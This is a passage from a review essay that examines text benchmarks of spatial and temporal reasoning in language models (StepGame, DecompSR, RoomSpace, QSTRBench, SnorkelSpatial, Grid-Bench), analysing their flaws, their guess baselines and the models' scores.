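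The features of an item can vary independently. The sentences are in order or shuffled, with or without distracting ones. Object names are codes, people's names, city names or invented words. The text is in English, Hindi, Swedish, or English with invented direction words. This is meant to separate abilities that a single score mixes together, such as handling longer chains and handling new words.

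In the main experiment, the models saw five worked examples and then a shuffled story without distracting sentences. These are the results for five of the models. DeepSeek R1, o1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops | 20 hops | 100 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 60% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 15% |
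| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 77% | 37% | 20% | 12% | 9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99% | 67% | 62% | 34% | 14% | 14% |
| o1 | 98% | 65% | 21% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 83% | 65% | 52% | 36% | 7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but their accuracy fell sharply at 50 hops and was approaching the guess rate at 100. McPheat and colleagues write that all the other reasoning models were near the guess rate by ten hops, but o4-mini scored 52 per cent, far above that rate. Claude's scores may be too low, because the researchers limited its replies to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while o4-mini used about 2,300 on an average ten-hop item. The researchers used their newest model, GPT-5.1, only to translate stories for a solver. Stronger models have come out since, so the 100-hop result may no longer hold.

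Guessing at random among eight answers is right 12.5 per cent of the time. A model can beat this without reading the story, because the two ends of a long walk are rarely in the same row or column. In a ten-step walk that can cross itself, about 73 per cent of the end points are diagonal to the start, so always answering "upper-right" would score about 18 per cent. That score approaches 25 per cent as the walk gets longer. GPT-4o's 21 per cent at ten hops is therefore hardly better than a fixed answer, and a fairer baseline would be the most common answer at each number of hops.

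Other scores are below the guess rate because reasoning models, at high k, often replied that the story did not contain enough information. McPheat and colleagues marked this reply as wrong, since their solver can always find the answer. The effect was strongest in o1, which scored 47 per cent at five hops without worked examples but 21 per cent with them, because the examples made it reply this way more often.

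The solver, however, uses the equal-distance rule, which the prompts never state and only the answers to some worked examples imply. In a two-hop item, the second step can go in any of seven directions, since it can't return to the start. Four of the seven partly undo a diagonal first step, and two partly undo a straight one. On average, then, three in seven two-hop items, or 43 per cent, have no definite answer without the rule. A model that solved all the others would score 57 per cent if it declined to answer these, and 71 per cent if it guessed among the three directions still possible. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and o1 all score in that range.

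The example answers in McPheat and colleagues' paper fit this explanation. For each of three models, the paper includes one correct and one incorrect answer at each k from 1 to 5, chosen at random. At two hops, all three correct answers follow from the directions alone, but the expected answers to the three questions the models got wrong depend on equal distances. In one, XIG is at XJE's 6 o'clock, and XEL is "upper and slightly to the right" of XIG. DeepSeek R1 put XEL to the upper right of XJE, which is a fair reading. The expected answer is "right", which is correct only if the steps are equal. Three pairs are too few to confirm the explanation, but adding one sentence about distance to the prompt would test it.

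The test with invented words also has problems. The worked examples gave each story twice, once with invented direction words and once in normal English, so that the model could learn the words by comparison. With invented words, GPT-4o's accuracy at one hop fell from 99 to 37 per cent, and o4-mini's from 99 to 51. At ten hops, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 21 to 10 per cent, and o4-mini's from 52 to 26. McPheat and colleagues conclude that the models can't apply rules systematically to new words.

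Three of the 25 sentence pairs in the worked examples contradict the others. For example, "voure" means "right" in every pair but one, where the English sentence puts an object at the 6:00 position (below). Each direction also has two invented words. A one-hop item contains only one relation, so a model that fails it has failed to learn the vocabulary. The drop at one hop is therefore no evidence about combining relations.

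Changing the objects' names made little difference, but changing the language did. Results were worst in Swedish, with GPT-4o at 82 per cent and o4-mini at only 30 per cent on one-hop items. One of the Swedish worked examples mistakenly places an object in the upper left corner where the English has lower left, so it no longer fits the answer given.

McPheat and colleagues also had models translate each story into formal statements for a solver. GPT-4o with the solver got about 90 per cent of ten-hop items right, against 21 per cent for GPT-4o alone, so reading was not the main obstacle at that length. At 100 hops, GPT-4o with the solver fell to about 20 per cent, and GPT-5.1 with the solver got 30 per cent. A single mistranslated sentence can make the answer wrong. A model that translates each sentence correctly 98.8 per cent of the time gets all 100 right in only 30 per cent of stories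 (0.988^100). Very long chains therefore test whether a model can read every sentence accurately as well as whether it can combine what it reads.

### Whether searching for the chain is spatial reasoning

Non-spatial tasks can also require searching shuffled sentences for a chain, such as working out how Ann is related to Tom from a list of "X is the mother of Y" statements. If this search is what makes StepGame hard, a low score shows a weakness in tracking links through text, and the model may still understand directions well.

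The reply is that spatial reasoning consists of finding and combining relations. Rizvi and colleagues write that identifying and composing spatial relations distinguishes it from other kinds of reasoning. Cohn and Blackwell also treat composition as one of the three main kinds of reasoning in qualitative calculi, along with finding converses and finding which relations can directly follow one another as objects move or change shape.

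DecompSR makes it possible to separate the two parts, because the same story can come in order or shuffled. In an ordered story, the model still has to combine every relation but hardly has to search. McPheat and colleagues ran this comparison with worked examples in order:

| Hops | o4-mini, ordered | o4-mini, shuffled | GPT-4o, ordered | GPT-4o, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 74% | 39% | 29% |
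| 10 | 80% | 65% | 24% | 20% |
| 20 | 77% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| 50 | 69% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| 100 | 39% | 7% | 14% | 16% |

o4-mini and GPT-4o fail for different reasons. Putting the sentences in order raised o4-mini's score at 50 hops from near the guess rate to 69 per cent, so most of its trouble with shuffled stories was finding the chain. GPT-4o did badly either way, so it could not combine long chains even when it didn't have to look for them. Davinci and Turbo resemble GPT-4o, since they failed many items after receiving GPT-4's chains. A low StepGame score can therefore come from poor searching or poor combining, and a tester who has only the shuffled version can't tell which. The prompts also matter, since o4-mini got 65 per cent of shuffled ten-hop stories right in this run and 52 per cent in the main experiment, which used different worked examples.

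Combining relations is part of spatial reasoning, but that does not make StepGame a test of spatial reasoning in general. On a grid with equal steps, combining directions only requires adding the horizontal and vertical steps separately. Other relations combine differently. In RCC-8, which describes how regions touch, overlap or contain one another, the right answer is often a list of possible relations. Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 language models on 1,602 questions about combining two relations, spread over nine calculi, along with questions on converses and neighbouring relations. Every model did better than guessing, but none was always right, and accuracy varied sharply between calculi. The easiest was the Point Algebra, which has only the relations before, equal and after, and the hardest was RCC-22, a finer version of RCC-8 with 22 relations. A model that adds grid steps without error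 may therefore still fail on questions about how regions relate.

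## Comparing the scenes and descriptions with ordinary ones

StepGame's questions can be answered by adding grid steps because every relation in it has a fixed length and angle. Ordinary descriptions are less exact. Someone who hears that the chemist is east of the station learns roughly which way to walk but not how far, and won't feel misled if the chemist is also slightly north. Li and colleagues describe this and other differences from everyday descriptions in the paper that introduced RoomSpace, their 2024 benchmark of furnished rooms.

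### What "east of" means

Li and colleagues write that in ordinary use "A is east of B" only orders two positions along one axis. The phrase has a narrower meaning in the datasets. In the table, x is the distance east and y is the distance north. The StepGame and RoomSpace rows follow the solvers in Li's thesis.

| Where the phrase occurs | Meaning of "A is east of B" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | x is larger for A than for B |
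| StepGame story | x is larger by exactly 1, and y is the same |
| StepGame question | x is larger by any amount, and y is the same |
| SpaRTUN | A's western edge is level with or beyond B's eastern edge |
| RoomSpace | x is larger by any amount, and y is the same |

Suppose a story states that A is left of B and that C is left of B. In ordinary use, these statements don't determine where A is relative to C. If B is at 0, A could be at −1 and C at −3, or the other way round, or one could be directly above the other. StepGame accepts only "overlap" as the relation between A and C, meaning that they are in the same place.

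Li and colleagues illustrate this kind of ambiguity with a different pair of sentences, "A is left of B" and "C is left of A". They write that A could be to the right of C, to its left or overlapping with it. This is wrong, because the second sentence means that A is to the right of C. They probably meant "C is left of B". The same mistake is in the conference version, published in August 2024, and in Li's thesis.

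The thesis also has a sound example, in which object 1 is north-east of object 2 and object 2 is south-west of object 3, so object 1 could be anywhere relative to object 3. This case is extreme. Of the 32 pairs of directions that are ambiguous without fixed distances, 28 leave three possible answers, and only the four pairs of opposite diagonals leave all nine. Li's table of all the combinations has errors in two entries. North-west followed by south or south-west should leave west, north-west and south-west, but the table has north instead of west. RoomSpace does not take its answers from this table, so the errors do not affect its items.

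Fixed steps occur in ordinary life, such as on a chessboard, in a spreadsheet or in directions like "one block east, then two blocks north". They also guarantee a single right answer, which makes scoring simple. A tester who explains the grid to the model can therefore use StepGame to check whether it can track positions on a grid. The score is poor evidence of how well a model handles descriptions that leave distances open, because the model must also recognize when they give too little information to answer the question.

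Angles cause a similar problem. Suppose the centre of a sofa is 3 metres east and 20 centimetres north of a lamp. Most people would say the sofa is east of the lamp. Li describes two formal methods for choosing the word. The cone-based method divides the compass into wedges and would give "east". The projection-based method, which RoomSpace uses, compares x and y separately, so the 20 centimetres would be enough to make the answer "north-east".

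### How the rules depend on the scene

Rizvi and colleagues classify scenes by the properties that decide which conclusions are valid. Their framework, SpaRC, has three pairs of properties:

- Objects are either points or have a size.
- Relations are either complete or incomplete. If they are complete, "A is right of B" means that A is only to the right, not also higher or lower. If they are incomplete, A could be higher or lower as well.
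- Distances are either specified, as on a grid with equal steps, or unspecified.

These three choices allow eight kinds of scene, and StepGame and SpaRTUN differ on all three. Rizvi and colleagues made two intermediate datasets by removing the fixed distances from StepGame and then also giving its objects a size. The last two columns of the table apply their definitions to two short stories, assuming that solid objects do not overlap.

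| Dataset | Objects | Relations | Distances | A is left of B, B is above C | A is left of B, C is left of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepGame | points | complete | specified | A is to the upper left of C | A and C are in the same place |
| StepGame without distances | points | complete | unspecified | A is to the upper left of C | A and C are level, order unknown |
| StepGame with sizes, without distances | have a size | complete | unspecified | A is left of C, above it, or both | nothing |
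| SpaRTUN | have a size | incomplete | unspecified | nothing | nothing |

A model that has learned StepGame's rule will therefore make mistakes in scenes with other properties, and one that answers cautiously in StepGame may be assuming a more ordinary scene.

Rizvi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal numbers for each true path length. They report F1, a score that penalises both missing and surplus relations in an answer. GPT-4 scored 54 on SpaRTUN, 41 on StepGame, 35 on the StepGame variant without distances and 33 on the one that adds sizes. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that the two new variants pose additional challenges. The share of completely correct answers supports this less clearly. It was 24 per cent on StepGame, and 24 and 22 per cent on the variants. When GPT-4 answered each question 20 times and the majority answer counted, the shares were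 29, 33 and 33 per cent, so the variants were no harder by this measure.

Each story in these datasets keeps to a single set of properties, whereas everyday descriptions mix them. For example, "the bench is two metres left of the gate, near the trees" gives one exact distance and one vague one. Rizvi and colleagues list the lack of such mixing as a limitation of their work.

### Sentence order and object names

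SpartQA and SpaRTUN do not use a fixed grid, but Li and colleagues criticise their scene descriptions. The descriptions list relations in random order and number objects that share the same size, colour and shape, which produces names such as "medium orange apple number two".

The first test item in SpaRTUN takes 78 words to describe two boxes and four apples. It introduces an apple in box one before mentioning that box one is inside box two, and it returns to the contents of box two in three separate sentences. A person might write:

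"Box one is inside box two and holds a yellow apple. Box two also holds another yellow apple and, south of it, two orange apples that touch, one south of the other."

This version has 32 words. It leaves out the apples' size, which is the same for all four, and whether any apple touches the edge of its box, which is probably what "covers" means in the original. Li and colleagues suggest a similar order, starting with how the boxes relate, then what is in each, and then how the objects relate.

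They argue that a reader spends effort working out which apple a sentence is about instead of where it is. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving models the same scenes in better prose. The nearest evidence is DecompSR's comparison of ordered and shuffled stories, in which order helped o4-mini far more than GPT-4o. Real descriptions also have to distinguish similar objects. People usually do this by position, as in "the orange apple nearest the edge", which takes spatial reasoning to understand, whereas a number does not.

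Formal vocabulary can also mislead a model. Rizvi and colleagues read 80 chains of reasoning by GPT-4 and Llama-2 70B and often found misread relations, especially about containment. In one, the story used "has" to describe a box with a white rectangle in it, and the model took this to mean that the rectangle was inside and touching the edge. The dataset uses "has" only for inside without touching the edge. Few people draw this distinction when they say that a box has something in it, so an error like this may reflect an unfamiliar convention more than weak spatial reasoning.

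### Whose left and right

"Left" and "right" can depend on the observer's viewpoint (a relative frame of reference) or on the object's own (an intrinsic frame). Compass directions belong to an absolute frame, which stays the same wherever anyone stands. Languages differ in which frame they mainly use. Li and colleagues mention Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian Aboriginal language that has no words for left and right and mostly uses compass directions.

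*FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) tests how language models handle these frames. In one of its examples, a cat is to the right of a dog that is facing the camera, and the question is where the cat is from the camera's point of view. If "right" follows the camera's view, the answer is right. If it means the dog's own right, the answer is left, because the dog faces the camera. Premsri and Kordjamshidi accept both answers, though their text pairs each with the wrong frame.

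The number of readings depends on the object that the sentence uses as a landmark:

| Landmark | Has its own front? | Can hold the other object? | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | no | no | 1 |
| Cow | yes | no | 2 |
| Box | no | yes | 2 |
| Car | yes | yes | 4 |

"To the right of the box" can mean outside the box on the right or inside it towards the right. With a car, each of these meanings also depends on whether "right" is the observer's or the driver's. The letters on StepGame's grid have no front and hold nothing, so the benchmark can use one fixed viewpoint without causing confusion. A good score on it is therefore no evidence that a model can choose between viewpoints.

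When the landmark was an animal and the sentence was ambiguous, GPT-4o seemed to repeat the direction word from the sentence. Among its correct answers, 84 per cent fit the camera's frame when it was asked for the camera's view, and 78 per cent fit the animal's frame when it was asked for the animal's view. For Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, the figures were 97 and 91 per cent. A model that consistently used one reading of the sentence would have favoured the same frame in both cases. Copying "right" from the sentence into the answer produces this switch between frames, and it also earns a high score because both readings count as correct.

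*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on changes of viewpoint in 100 simulated houses and eight languages. Some questions ask a model to convert a direction in the house into one from a person's point of view, or the reverse. Among the models that could answer simple questions about objects, none scored even half as well on the viewpoint questions in any language. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89 per cent on the object questions and 23 per cent on the viewpoint questions. GPT-4o scored 32 per cent in English and 34 per cent when the scene was given as structured text, so the prose was not the main reason for its low score.

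People did even worse than the models on the viewpoint questions. At least three native speakers of each of the eight languages tried a sample of the same items without taking notes, and they scored zero on these questions in every language. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of working memory. But skipped questions counted as wrong, and many of the skipped items were viewpoint questions. An unclear answer format could also have produced the zeros. Until people can do these items with pencil and paper, the models' low scores are weak evidence that the models lack an ordinary ability.

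### Furnished rooms in RoomSpace

RoomSpace takes its scenes from ProcTHOR, a program that generates simulated homes and records where everything is. Li and colleagues used it to make single square rooms (kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms), each with a door in the middle of the south wall. Each story covers three to seven of the larger objects, such as a bed, a fridge or a painting.

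To describe a room, the program can state which ninth of the room each object is in, and optionally whether the object touches a wall. It can also state the direction from one object to another, and optionally a rough distance. In the simplest version, "a short distance" means up to half the width of the room and "a far distance" means anything more. Combining these options gives eight kinds of story.

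The top-down view uses compass directions. In the north-facing view, the reader imagines standing at the south door looking in, and the directions are left, right, "in front of" and "behind".

Because a story gives only some of the relations, Li and colleagues accept any answer that fits it. Their checker treats each object as a point on a 9 × 9 or 12 × 12 grid and searches for a layout that satisfies every sentence. It places one object at a time and goes back a step whenever the remaining objects cannot be placed. For a yes/no question, such as whether the fridge could be behind the shelves, it adds the proposed relation to the story and searches again. If a layout exists, the answer is "yes". For a question about where an object is, it tries all nine relations and keeps every one that allows a layout.

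For example, suppose a bed is north-east of a chair and the chair is south-west of a desk. The checker finds a layout for all nine relations between the bed and the desk, so any of them is correct. If the story also places the bed in the south-east of the room and the desk in the north-west, the only correct answer is that the bed is south-east of the desk.

Li and colleagues report that when stories include distances, the checker sometimes finds no layout that fits, even though every story describes a real layout in the simulator. It then answers "no" to every yes/no question. This happens more often on the smaller grid, probably because the grid is too coarse to represent the real positions. Mismatched definitions of distance may add to the problem. With three levels of distance, the stories place the limits at thirds of the room's diagonal, but a table of the checker's rules in Li's thesis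 places them at thirds of the room's width. If the program follows that table, two objects 1.5 metres apart in a room 4 metres wide are "close" in the story but not for the checker.

In the north-facing view, the program uses "in front of" for whichever object is further north, but most English speakers would use it for the nearer one. In the sample story, the viewer stands at the south door of a kitchen, with the dining table in the centre and the counter top in the north-west. The table is nearer, but the story puts the counter top "in front of" it, so on the usual reading the story contradicts itself.

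The choice of view made little difference when the story itself used "in front of", since a model can chain such sentences without knowing which way "front" points. Accuracy fell when the story gave compass positions and only the question used "in front of" or "behind". Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the mixture of views, but models may also have read "in front of" in the usual way, which would make them answer these questions backwards.

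### Why RoomSpace scores fall and rise

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3 Davinci, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in versions available in 2023, and GPT-4 usually did best. Accuracy fell as the number of objects grew, which they attribute to longer chains of reasoning. It generally rose as the story stated more relations among the same objects, which they explain by the extra relations making it possible to reach an answer in fewer steps.

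The scores are strangely low for yes/no questions, since random guessing would get about half of them right. Turbo got none right with six objects and five relations. In the same kind of story with five objects and four relations, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Li tested later, answered only 31 of 96 questions correctly but still beat GPT-4.

A possible explanation is that the correct answer is usually "yes". The questions ask whether one object *could* be in a certain direction from another, and a story with few relations leaves most directions possible. When a story about n objects states n − 1 relations, they form a chain, and the question is about its two ends. The story fixes the east–west order of the ends only if every step in the chain goes the same way. For objects in random order, the chance of this is 2/n!, which is 1 in 3 for three objects and 1 in 60 for five. The same chances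 apply to the north–south order. If the question names one of the eight directions at random, "yes" is correct for 63 per cent of questions about three objects and 98 per cent of those about five.

A model could always answer "yes" to one possible direction and "no" to the other seven. It would be right when the question names that one direction, which is one time in eight, and whenever the correct answer is "no". Its expected score is therefore 1/8 plus the share of "no" answers in the key. The table compares this score with Li's results for Llama-3-8B.

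| Objects | Relations stated | "Yes" is correct | Predicted score | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 90% | 23% | 22% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 15% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 5 | 99.7% | 13% | 4% |
| 5 | 9 | 39% | 74% | 64% |

In the last row, the story states every relation except the one in the question, so "no" is correct much more often. The prediction assumes that objects are in random positions and that no two are exactly level. The comparison covers only one small model and at most 100 questions per row. Even so, the prediction reproduces both trends that Li and colleagues report, without assuming any loss of accuracy over longer chains.

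The low scores reflect a weakness in spatial reasoning, the failure to consider other layouts, but they are poor evidence about how many relations a model can combine. A program that always printed "yes" would score about 98 per cent with five objects and four relations, far above GPT-4. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers at each level of difficulty would remove this effect. Questions that ask for every possible relation would directly test whether a model considers other layouts. RoomSpace includes such questions, but Li and colleagues did not use them in their tests.

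### What RoomSpace leaves out

RoomSpace's scenes are closer to ordinary ones than StepGame's, but still simple. Every room is square and unconnected to any other. Directions depend only on the centres of objects, so even a long sofa is treated as a point. The sentences come from templates. Li and colleagues also generated sets of 1,000 and 10,000 rooms, but their published results come from the set of 100. Even in that set, a few rooms, mostly bathrooms, did not have enough large objects for the longer stories.

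Li argues that RoomSpace resembles everyday tasks and gives the example of asking a household robot where the cup is relative to the microwave. But the stories leave out small objects that rest on furniture, such as cups. She also gives the example of asking whether a chair is between a table and a wall, but the dataset has no relation for "between". The simulator records which way each object faces, so a later version could include questions about what is in front of the sofa from the sofa's own viewpoint, which the current questions never require.

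Later work has mostly adopted RoomSpace's idea of realistic rooms, not its dataset. The project's website, *RoomSpace Benchmark*, reports results for GPT models, and Li's thesis adds three Llama models. Cohn and Blackwell cite RoomSpace but build their own questions from formal calculi. Pan and colleagues also use ProcTHOR, but for multi-room houses. *FloorplanQA* (2025) replaces the sentences with structured data on the position, size and orientation of objects. This removes doubts about wording, but the benchmark no longer tests whether a model understands a verbal description. *SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) instead includes 105 real scenes described in people's own words.

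RoomSpace's furniture also stays where it is. A story never mentions a time, so no answer depends on when someone asks the question.

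## What is missing when nothing in the scene moves

Suppose a trolley stands 8 metres west of a shelf. In a static story, the answer to where the trolley is relative to the shelf is always "west". If the trolley instead rolls east at 1 metre per second on a track that runs past the shelf, it passes the shelf after 8 seconds, so the right answer is "west" after 5 seconds and "east" after 10. A static item mentions no time, so it cannot include this question, and a static story that included both answers would contradict itself.

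### What time adds to a spatial question

The same trolley can illustrate each thing that time adds:

| What time adds | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Where is the trolley after 5 seconds, and after 10? | 3 m west, then 2 m east |
| Order of events | Someone puts a barrier on the track 2 m west of the shelf. Where is the trolley after 10 seconds? | 2 m west if the barrier came at 4 seconds, 2 m east if it came at 7 |
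| Duration | The trolley stops for 4 seconds on the way. Where is it after 10? | 2 m west |
| Updating after a change | Someone moves the shelf 5 m further east at 3 seconds. Where is the trolley after 10? | 3 m west |
| Predicting the next state | When will the trolley reach the shelf? | after 8 seconds |
| Old or partial observations | The last camera image is 6 seconds old, and the speed is between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. Where is the trolley now? | between 5 m west and 1 m east |

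In the last row, the correct answer is that the trolley could be on either side of the shelf. At these speeds, it is certainly west of the shelf for the first 5.3 seconds (8 ÷ 1.5) and certainly east of it after 16 seconds (8 ÷ 0.5). A model that acts on an old image has to work out whether the image is still recent enough to rely on.

Some of bAbI's other tasks involve time. In one, Mary goes to the bathroom and later to the office, and the question is where she is. Other stories have people picking up and dropping objects, or use words such as "yesterday". But the rooms in these tasks are only names, so the answer would be the same whether the office was next door to the bathroom or in another city. In the two tasks that have directions, nothing moves. bAbI therefore tests space and time separately, and a model could pass all twenty tasks without working out how movement changes the direction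 from one thing to another.

### Allen's relations between intervals

Researchers have formal tools for time that resemble RCC-8, the calculus of regions. In *Maintaining knowledge about temporal intervals* (1983), James Allen proposed thirteen relations between intervals of time, exactly one of which holds between any two intervals.

| Relation of X to Y | Meaning | Converse |
|---|---|---|
| before | X ends before Y starts | after |
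| meets | X ends at the moment Y starts | met by |
| overlaps | X starts first and ends partway through Y | overlapped by |
| starts | they start together and X ends first | started by |
| during | X starts after Y and ends before it | contains |
| finishes | X starts after Y and they end together | finished by |
| equal | they start and end together | equal |

The list is complete because X can start only before Y starts, when Y starts, partway through Y, when Y ends, or after Y ends. These starts allow 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1 possible endings respectively, thirteen in total.

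When a spatial relation holds for a limited time, that time is an interval that can be compared with others. If a trolley is west of a shelf from 0 to 8 seconds and a door is open from 6 to 12 seconds, the first interval overlaps the second, so the trolley is west of the shelf for the first two seconds that the door is open.

A solver can combine these relations as it combines spatial ones, and the result is often a list of possibilities. Freksa (1991), in *Conceptual Neighborhood and its role in temporal and spatial reasoning*, gives an example in which A takes place during B, and C starts B. If a guard takes a break during a night shift that starts with a briefing, the break could fall within the briefing, start during it and end with it, start during it and end after it, start the moment it ends, or start later. The other eight relations between the break and the briefing are impossible.

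Allen's relations give the order of events but not how long they last. "A before B" is true whether A took a second or a year. An extension called INDU also specifies whether A is shorter than, as long as or longer than B. This splits six of the thirteen relations into three each, for a total of 25. The other seven, such as "during", already determine how the two durations compare.

### Which relation can come next

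Freksa calls two relations conceptual neighbours if one can turn directly into the other as the events grow or shrink continuously. "Before" and "meets" are neighbours, because the first event can lengthen until it ends just as the second begins. "Before" and "overlaps" are not neighbours, because the events have to meet before they can overlap.

The same idea applies to space. Suppose the trolley rolls into a storage bay marked on the floor. In RCC-8, the trolley and the bay are first disconnected, then touch, then partially overlap. The trolley is then inside the bay and touching its edge, and finally inside and clear of the edge. If it moves continuously, it cannot skip a step. So if one camera image shows the trolley outside the bay and the next shows it well inside, it must have crossed the edge in between, even though no image shows it. We cannot infer how long each step took.

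Neighbouring relations also limit the effect of small observation errors. If A meets B and C takes place during B, then A is before C. If the observer was slightly wrong and A actually overlaps B, there are five possible relations between A and C, one of which is still "before". Freksa found that replacing a relation with its neighbour never changes the conclusion to one unconnected to the original.

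### Formal questions about space and time in QSTRBench

In QSTRBench, Cohn and Blackwell tested whether models can use these formal tools. Each prompt defines the relations of one calculus and asks one question about objects called x and y. The benchmark has 1,806 questions: 102 about converses, 102 about conceptual neighbours, and 1,602 about combining two relations. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right relations.

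OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, scored highest of the 32 models, at 92 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored only 22 per cent, although the older GPT-5 was among the best. GPT-5.1 probably scored low because it did so little working, averaging 24 tokens per question against 4,149 for GPT-5. Newer models have come out since.

The scores of GPT-5.2 at high effort, averaged over three runs, differ by calculus:

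| Calculus | Subject | Relations | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Algebra | moments in time | 3 | 15 | 100% |
| Cardinal Direction Calculus | compass directions | 9 | 99 | 100% |
| STAR | directions by numbered sector | 9 | 99 | 100% |
| Allen's Interval Algebra | intervals | 13 | 195 | 99% |
| INDU | intervals and their lengths | 25 | 675 | 98% |
| RCC-5 | regions | 5 | 35 | 95% |
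| RCC-8 | regions | 8 | 80 | 95% |
| Nine-intersection model | regions | 8 | 80 | 95% |
| RCC-22 | regions, including hollow shapes | 22 | 528 | 78% |

RCC-22 questions account for 82 per cent of this model's errors. The model scored 98 per cent on the other eight calculi together, so its overall score depends heavily on how many RCC-22 questions the benchmark contains.

Outside RCC-22, GPT-5.2's errors were mostly about change. On INDU, Allen's algebra, RCC-8 and the nine-intersection model, it got 58 of 162 questions about neighbours wrong (36 per cent), compared with 13 of the 2,928 other questions (0.4 per cent). Neighbour questions were usually the hardest across all models.

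Some of these errors may come from the answer key. The prompt defines neighbours as relations that can follow directly when x or y deforms or moves. If x and y are equal intervals and x slides slightly earlier, the relation changes directly from "equal" to "overlaps". In Freksa's network, however, the neighbours of "equal" are only "starts", "finishes" and their converses, because Freksa changes one end of an interval at a time. GPT-5.2 repeatedly lost marks for listing extra neighbours of "equal" and "during". If the key follows Freksa's network, some of those extra relations could be correct under the prompt's definition. Cohn and Blackwell copied the neighbours for eight of the calculi from the literature, so software did not check this part of the key.

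The answer key does not explain every mistake. In RCC-8, GPT-5.2 never listed "equal" as a neighbour of "partially overlapping", although two identical coasters make this change when one slides over the other until they line up.

Cohn and Blackwell also changed the names of the relations to see whether models were recalling published tables. They ran these tests only on OpenAI's o1. Invented names, such as "asharge" for "disconnected", generally made little difference. With the RCC-8 names swapped, so that "PO" meant disconnected, o1 still scored 80 per cent, and with no definitions it scored 81. Its score fell to 53 per cent when invented names were combined with diagrams made of typed characters. Invented words hurt performance much more in DecompSR, probably because its prompts did not define them, whereas QSTRBench's do.

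Three of QSTRBench's nine calculi are about time, so it is broader than the toy datasets. But no question combines a temporal calculus with a spatial one, so only the questions about neighbours involve both space and time. Cohn and Blackwell considered the Qualitative Trajectory Calculus, which describes how objects move relative to each other. They left it out because it has many versions and usually at most one relation lies between any other two.

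### Moving particles on a board

A more direct way to add time is to change a scene step by step and ask about the result. The data company Snorkel AI does this in its benchmark SnorkelSpatial (*Introducing SnorkelSpatial*, 2025). The scene is a board of 20 by 20 tiles with three particles on it. A particle can turn, or step forward, backward, left or right relative to the way it faces. The board can move and turn in the same ways, carrying the particles with it. The model reads the starting positions and a list of 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 actions, then gives one fact about the final state, such as a particle's position, tile or direction. A program computes the correct answer by running the actions.

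The number of actions overstates the difficulty of some problems, much as k does in StepGame. In one sample problem, particle P1 faces south. P2 turns by 90 degrees, P1 moves back one step, P2 turns by 0 degrees, and the board turns by 180 degrees. The question is which way P1 now faces. The answer is north, and only the board's turn affects it. Moves never change a direction, so any question about direction requires only adding up the turns of the board and the particles concerned.

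The company found that direction questions were the easiest and tile questions the hardest for the top models. Questions about one object relative to another were harder than questions about a single object, because the model has to track both objects. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), a set of text-only navigation tasks, found a similar weakness in GPT-4o and a large Qwen model when directions depended on which way the agent faced. The models began their reasoning with the correct layout but did not keep it consistent as the agent moved.

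On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, which the company has since archived, GPT-5.4 scored 99 per cent on the 330 problems. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning came next with 85, while o3 scored 77 and GPT-5 scored 74. Nineteen of the 33 models scored between 11 and 16 per cent, which may be little better than guessing. If the five question types are equally common, a model that guessed on the two types about directions and got the other three wrong would score about 10 per cent.

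Some of the low scores are suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15 per cent here, yet it was among the best models on DecompSR and QSTRBench. A question counts as wrong if ten attempts all fail to produce a readable answer, so trouble with the answer format could explain a score like this.

GPT-5.4's score is strong evidence that it could apply a long list of stated moves to a few objects. The score may also partly reflect practice on similar problems. *Learning from Less* (2026) used the same kind of board to generate problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatically checked answers. Snorkel AI does not report whether GPT-5.4 had such training.

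### Predicting a whole grid

SnorkelSpatial requires one fact about the final state, but *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) requires the value of every cell after the last event. The model receives a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events. The grids have two, three or four dimensions. Each item uses one of eight operations, such as reflecting a box of cells, recolouring a connected patch or sliding objects until something blocks them. Most lists also include events that set a single cell.

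An example from the paper shows why order matters. Rows are numbered downward and columns to the right. An object at row 3, column 0 moves one cell right. An obstacle then appears at row 1, column 1. The object next moves up by at most two cells, but the obstacle stops it at row 2, column 1. If the obstacle had appeared after the second move, the object would have reached row 1.

Xu and colleagues tested six models in September 2026, with 192 grids at each number of events. With no events, when the model only had to copy the grid, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 5 Sonnet got every one right. Their accuracy fell quickly as events were added. The table compares it with a simple prediction. If a model gets each event right as often as it got a single event right, its accuracy after T events should be its one-event accuracy to the power T.

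| Events | GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted | GPT-5.6 Sol, measured | Claude 5 Sonnet, predicted | Claude 5 Sonnet, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 71% | 71% |
| 8 | 68% | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| 16 | 46% | 45% | under 1% | 32% |
| 32 | 22% | 30% | under 1% | 18% |
| 64 | 5% | 13% | under 1% | 7% |

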